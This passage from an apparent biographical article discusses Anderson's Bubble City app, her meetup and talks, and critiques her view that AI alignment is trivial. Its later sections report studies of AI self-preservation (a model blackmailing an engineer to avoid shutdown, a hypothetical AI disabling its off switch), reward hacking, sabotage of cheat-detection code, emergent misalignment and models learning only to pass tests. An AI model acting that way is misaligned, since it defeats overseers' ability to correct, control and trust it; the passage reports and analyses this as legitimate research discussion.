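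Users would adjust a bubble by swiping a message away or asking for more like it, and could inspect what the filter had removed. Authors would see how many people had seen their messages and any replies, but not who liked them. Readers would see AI-written summaries instead of headlines, which Anderson expects to end clickbait. Bubbles could also be nested, with an outer one removing illegal content and an optional inner one removing spam and hate speech.

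Jim Rutt, the host, objected that conversations would stop making sense if each participant saw a different selection of messages. Anderson agreed that they would become more fractured, because people could filter out any opinion they chose, but said that anyone who opened a thread would see all of it.

Reading would be free and posting would cost a penny, which would pay for the service and discourage spam. Anderson described three ways to match messages with readers: the reversed search engine in her Google patents, a commercial language model such as GPT, or UM1. Rutt put the cost of a GPT request at about two cents at the time, so the service would have lost money on every post it classified that way. UM1 would cost far less to run, and Anderson owns it. That cost advantage shrank in July 2024, when OpenAI began selling a small model, GPT-4o mini, at 15 cents per million tokens of input.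 At that price, a 1,000-token request costs less than a fiftieth of a cent.

The design also requires the filter to do more than UM1 has been shown to do. Anderson wants it to recognise a writer's intentions, such as political persuasion hidden in a comment on the news, and she told Rutt that the AI enforcing the legal limits would be completely reliable. No classifier is completely reliable, and one that has learned only syntax is poorly equipped to detect hidden motives. A large language model would be the most realistic of her three options for detecting them.

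In 2023 Anderson thought four people could build Bubble City in about four months, if she could find the money. Two years later she was building it with AI tools that write code from a description. That July, Anderson (2025) told an online group for users of Clojure, the programming language used for most of the app, that a first test version might be ready in a couple of weeks. She planned to start a new company around it and was looking for programmers and funds. She did not mention Organic Learning or say which of the three methods would route the messages. It is unknown whether the test version appeared.

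## Meetups, talks and the case against AI risk

Anderson has presented her ideas on her websites and in talks, mostly at an AI meetup she ran for five years in the San Francisco Bay Area. She has also applied them to AI risk in podcast interviews and in her biography. She thinks alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers and users intend, is trivial. Many safety researchers disagree, and several experiments since 2025 are evidence against part of her case.

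### The meetup

JunLing Hu created the group and hosted a handful of meetings before Anderson took over, according to its Meetup page, Zeroth Principles of AI. Anderson then held two meetings a month. The total is "100+" in her own biography, about 110 on the group's page and 115 in one of her speaker biographies. These figures roughly fit two meetings a month for five years, which would make 120, since some were probably cancelled. The exact years are unknown, but the meetings ended before she left Sensai, because the speaker biography refers to them as past while still listing her as the company's chief technology officer.

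The meetings covered various AI topics, and Anderson often brought in her holistic, or model-free, point of view. Most included an hour of what she calls "AI Improv", in which she says she led the audience "to discover new truths about AI". The meetup also incorporated her Holistic Salons, discussions she had previously held at home.

A recorded session called "Model Free Methods Workshop" gives a better idea of how she taught. Participants solved each of four problems by both reductionist and holistic methods. One was mind reading, by which she presumably meant guessing what another person is thinking. This suits her argument because people do it all the time without being able to explain how.

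After Anderson, Peter Kane ran the group for a few years as a San Francisco non-profit that organised scientific gatherings to help disease research. That activity later moved to other organisations. Anderson then revived the group for workshops on her own theories, ChatGPT and AI ethics, and changed its name from "Silicon Valley Artificial Intelligence" to "Zeroth Principles of AI". The "Bay Area AI MeetUp" in her speaker biography is almost certainly the same group. The inclusion of ChatGPT suggests that the revival came after its release in November 2022. Anderson still linked to the group in her 2024 biography, but it is unclear whether it meets now.

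### Recorded talks and podcasts

Videos from the meetup are on Vimeo. On its page, the group recommends starting with a short one called "Dual Process Theory", the psychologists' term for Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking.

Anderson has also spoken at least twice to the Northwest AGI Forum, a discussion group on artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. In the first talk, which lasted 20 minutes, she argued that machine learning is not scientific. She returned some months later, showed a few of the same slides and spent most of the session answering questions about anything on her website. She told the group she wanted to explain why machine learning works, since software manuals already explain how.

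In her first appearance on The Futurists, in 2023, she predicted that licensed professions will have to use AI and that people will train "home-schooled" AI on their own computers. She thought an AI might be more impartial than a jury. This is possible because an AI has no stake in the verdict, but a system that learns from human writing can also learn human prejudices. She also said that small syntax models outperform large language models. Her published results support this only for speed and cost on simple sorting tasks.

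The second episode, released on 19 July 2024, mostly covered Anderson's criticisms of current systems. She argued that generative AI uses too much computing power and that adding hardware will not produce general intelligence. She proposed instead the Darwinian approach she takes in Organic Learning, which she said would also save a lot of energy. Language models have improved greatly since then, partly through more computing power and partly through new training methods, so the limit she predicted has not appeared yet.

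She defended generative AI against one common charge, saying it is not "a plagiarism machine". This is mostly right, because models usually compose new sentences from patterns they have learned, but they also memorise some passages. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce more than 600 pieces of its training text word for word.

### Why Anderson thinks alignment is trivial

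Anderson's two main claims about risk, both made in the 2023 episode, are that alignment is trivial and that malevolent behavior must be intentionally programmed. In her biography she adds that paperclip maximizers are "old AI and now totally irrelevant".

The paperclip maximizer comes from a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. Designers give a very capable AI the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it pursues that goal no matter whom it harms. Suppose the AI expects its owners to switch it off after 1,000 paperclips. It could instead try to disable the switch, with a 60% chance of going on to make a million paperclips and a 40% chance that the owners catch it and scrap it before it makes any. Trying to disable the switch yields 600,000 paperclips on average, so the AI does it. It doesn't hate its owners, but its goal gives no weight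 to their interests.

Anderson has written a Substack post on alignment and summarised it in a three-minute silent video. Judging by her other writing, she probably argues that a paperclip maximizer is an extreme case of 20th-century AI, in which a programmer writes down a goal and a simplified model of the world. Anything the programmer leaves out has no value in the machine's calculations. A language model has no goal written into its code and learns instead from a vast amount of human writing, in which people who ask for paperclips never want the factory's staff killed to get them. On this view, the model picks up ordinary human limits from that writing and would be malicious only if somebody deliberately made it so.

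Others have reached similar conclusions. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* argues that language is full of obligations. A promise binds the person who makes it, for instance, and making an excuse means admitting that there was a standard to meet. A system that learns language on a large scale learns these relations too, and seems to come away with "strong tendencies toward human-normative behavior". *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* relies more on observation. In the classic story about losing control of AI, heavy training makes systems value the wrong things, but the author finds actual systems "really nice and somewhat naive", even as they get smarter. The author is only "fairly convinced" and invites counter-evidence.

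The weak point in this reasoning is the step from understanding people to treating them well. A good confidence trickster understands what the victim wants. Human writing is also full of tricksters, murderers, tyrants and rogue computers, and a model that can predict the next line of a novel has to be able to predict what such characters would say. Anderson's theory explains how a machine could learn what people mean by "harm", but not why it would avoid causing it.

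### Harm without malice

Anderson's claim about malevolence also misses the main worry. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the field, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) wrote that powerful AI systems could threaten humanity through "mere indifference to human values". They focused on systems that behave harmfully even though their owners mean well. One of their examples is the 2010 "flash crash", when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Rapid automated trading contributed to it, but nobody had programmed the software to cause a crash.

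The survey also covers the argument that very different goals can lead to the same dangerous behavior. Whatever an AI's goal is, extra resources usually help it achieve more, and it can't pursue the goal at all once someone has switched it off. A machine might therefore resist being switched off even if no programmer told it to. This argument applies most clearly to systems that plan ahead to achieve a goal, and less to a program that only sorts messages, such as Anderson's UM1.

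Anderson's answer is reasonable for the language models of 2020, which predicted text and pursued no particular goal. But developers now also train models through reinforcement learning, using scores on tasks as rewards, to produce agents that work towards a goal for hours. A score is a simplified statement of what the developers want, much like the paperclip count. A coding agent rewarded for passing a set of tests, for example, may learn to tamper with the tests, which researchers call reward hacking. This brings back the old problem of a goal that leaves something out, although it does not turn the agent into a paperclip maximizer, because a trained network does not necessarily have a high score as its goal.

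Sotala and Yampolskiy do give Anderson some support on design. They named human-like architectures as one of the two most promising long-term approaches to safe AI, and Anderson wants to build more biologically plausible systems. The other approach was value learning, in which a machine works out what people value instead of relying on a programmer's list. Anderson seems to expect something close to this from any system that understands language, whereas Sotala and Yampolskiy treat it as a research problem.

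It is unclear whether any alignment researcher has replied to Anderson directly. But her claim that malevolence must be programmed is specific enough to test, and others have tested it in experiments without mentioning her.

### Bad behavior that nobody specified

In the best-known of these experiments, described in *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. The examples contain no discussion of morality or of AI.

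The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice to a user who was merely bored. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

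Betley and colleagues also trained comparison models to find out what caused the change. A model trained on secure code stayed well behaved, as did one trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The faulty code was therefore not enough by itself to cause the change. The model seems to have learned a pattern of quietly harming someone who trusted the assistant, and to have extended it to other subjects.

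This contradicts Anderson's claim, taken literally, because nobody wrote or requested the remarks about enslaving humans. She could reply that the researchers chose the bad examples on purpose, and that training is the modern equivalent of programming. That would save part of her claim, but the claim would no longer be reassuring, because if training on a few thousand flawed programs can have effects this broad, a developer could cause them by accident.

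Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, came closer to such an accident in November 2025. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training that were vulnerable to those tricks. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also developed bad behavior they had not trained. When they asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of trials. Supplying the tricks made the experiment partly artificial, but reward hacking is also common in ordinary training.

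The text about AI in a model's training data can also affect its behavior. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained language models from scratch on text with different amounts of writing about AI, then had them choose between aligned and misaligned actions. More text about AI behaving badly led to more misaligned choices, while more text about AI behaving well cut their share from 45% to 9% without much loss of general ability. Stories about paperclip maximizers may therefore be relevant to modern AI after all, as part of its training data. The result also helps Anderson's side, because changing the training text is a fairly simple remedy.

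Anthropic's explanation, which fits these findings, is that people who use an AI assistant are mostly dealing with a character, the Assistant, whose traits account for much of what the system does. Training on sabotaged code would then teach the model that the Assistant is the sort of character who sabotages code and probably has other faults too. Anthropic's post describes two opposing views of what lies behind the character. On one view, the underlying model is like an operating system that merely runs a simulation containing the Assistant. On the other, the model has its own aims and plays the Assistant only when that serves them. Anderson's optimism would be much better founded if the first view were right, because making AI safe would then be largely a matter of giving it a good character.

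### How easy alignment has been so far

Anthropic's attempts to correct its own models provide evidence for both sides. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues at the company put models in fictional situations where they had a goal, access to email and a reason to expect a shutdown. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer to prevent its shutdown in more than 95% of cases, according to the technology company Apolo, although nobody had trained it to blackmail people. The researchers had designed the situation to leave few other ways out, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen in normal use.

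By May 2026 Anthropic had found a way to remove much of this kind of behavior. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehavior then fell to about zero on a test in which they faced fictional dilemmas themselves. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. These results fit Anderson's view that a machine can learn things from examples that no programmer could list.

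The same work shows why a good test score can mislead. When the researchers trained models directly on cases like those in the test, the scores improved but the models did no better on separate audits, apparently because they had learned little beyond how to handle the test. If alignment were trivial, such direct training would presumably have been enough.

Some specialists have nevertheless become much less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thought that current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. That is a large move towards Anderson's view, but few people would call a problem with a 5%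 chance of causing human extinction trivial.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether developers will be able to see what is wrong with a model. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is "quite positive" about how well aligned current models are and "very worried" about future ones. It uses a scale of difficulty devised by Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, on which the easiest level is "trivial", and agrees that alignment is near that end if developers only have to find obvious misbehavior and train it away. Alignment becomes much harder if a model is more capable than the people checking it, because they may not recognize a bad answer or notice that the model behaves well only during tests.

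Anderson's forecast of home-schooled AI raises another difficulty for her case against AI risk. If anyone can train a capable system on a laptop, some people can deliberately make a malevolent one, which her own claim allows for. Others could train theirs badly by accident, with no safety team to notice.
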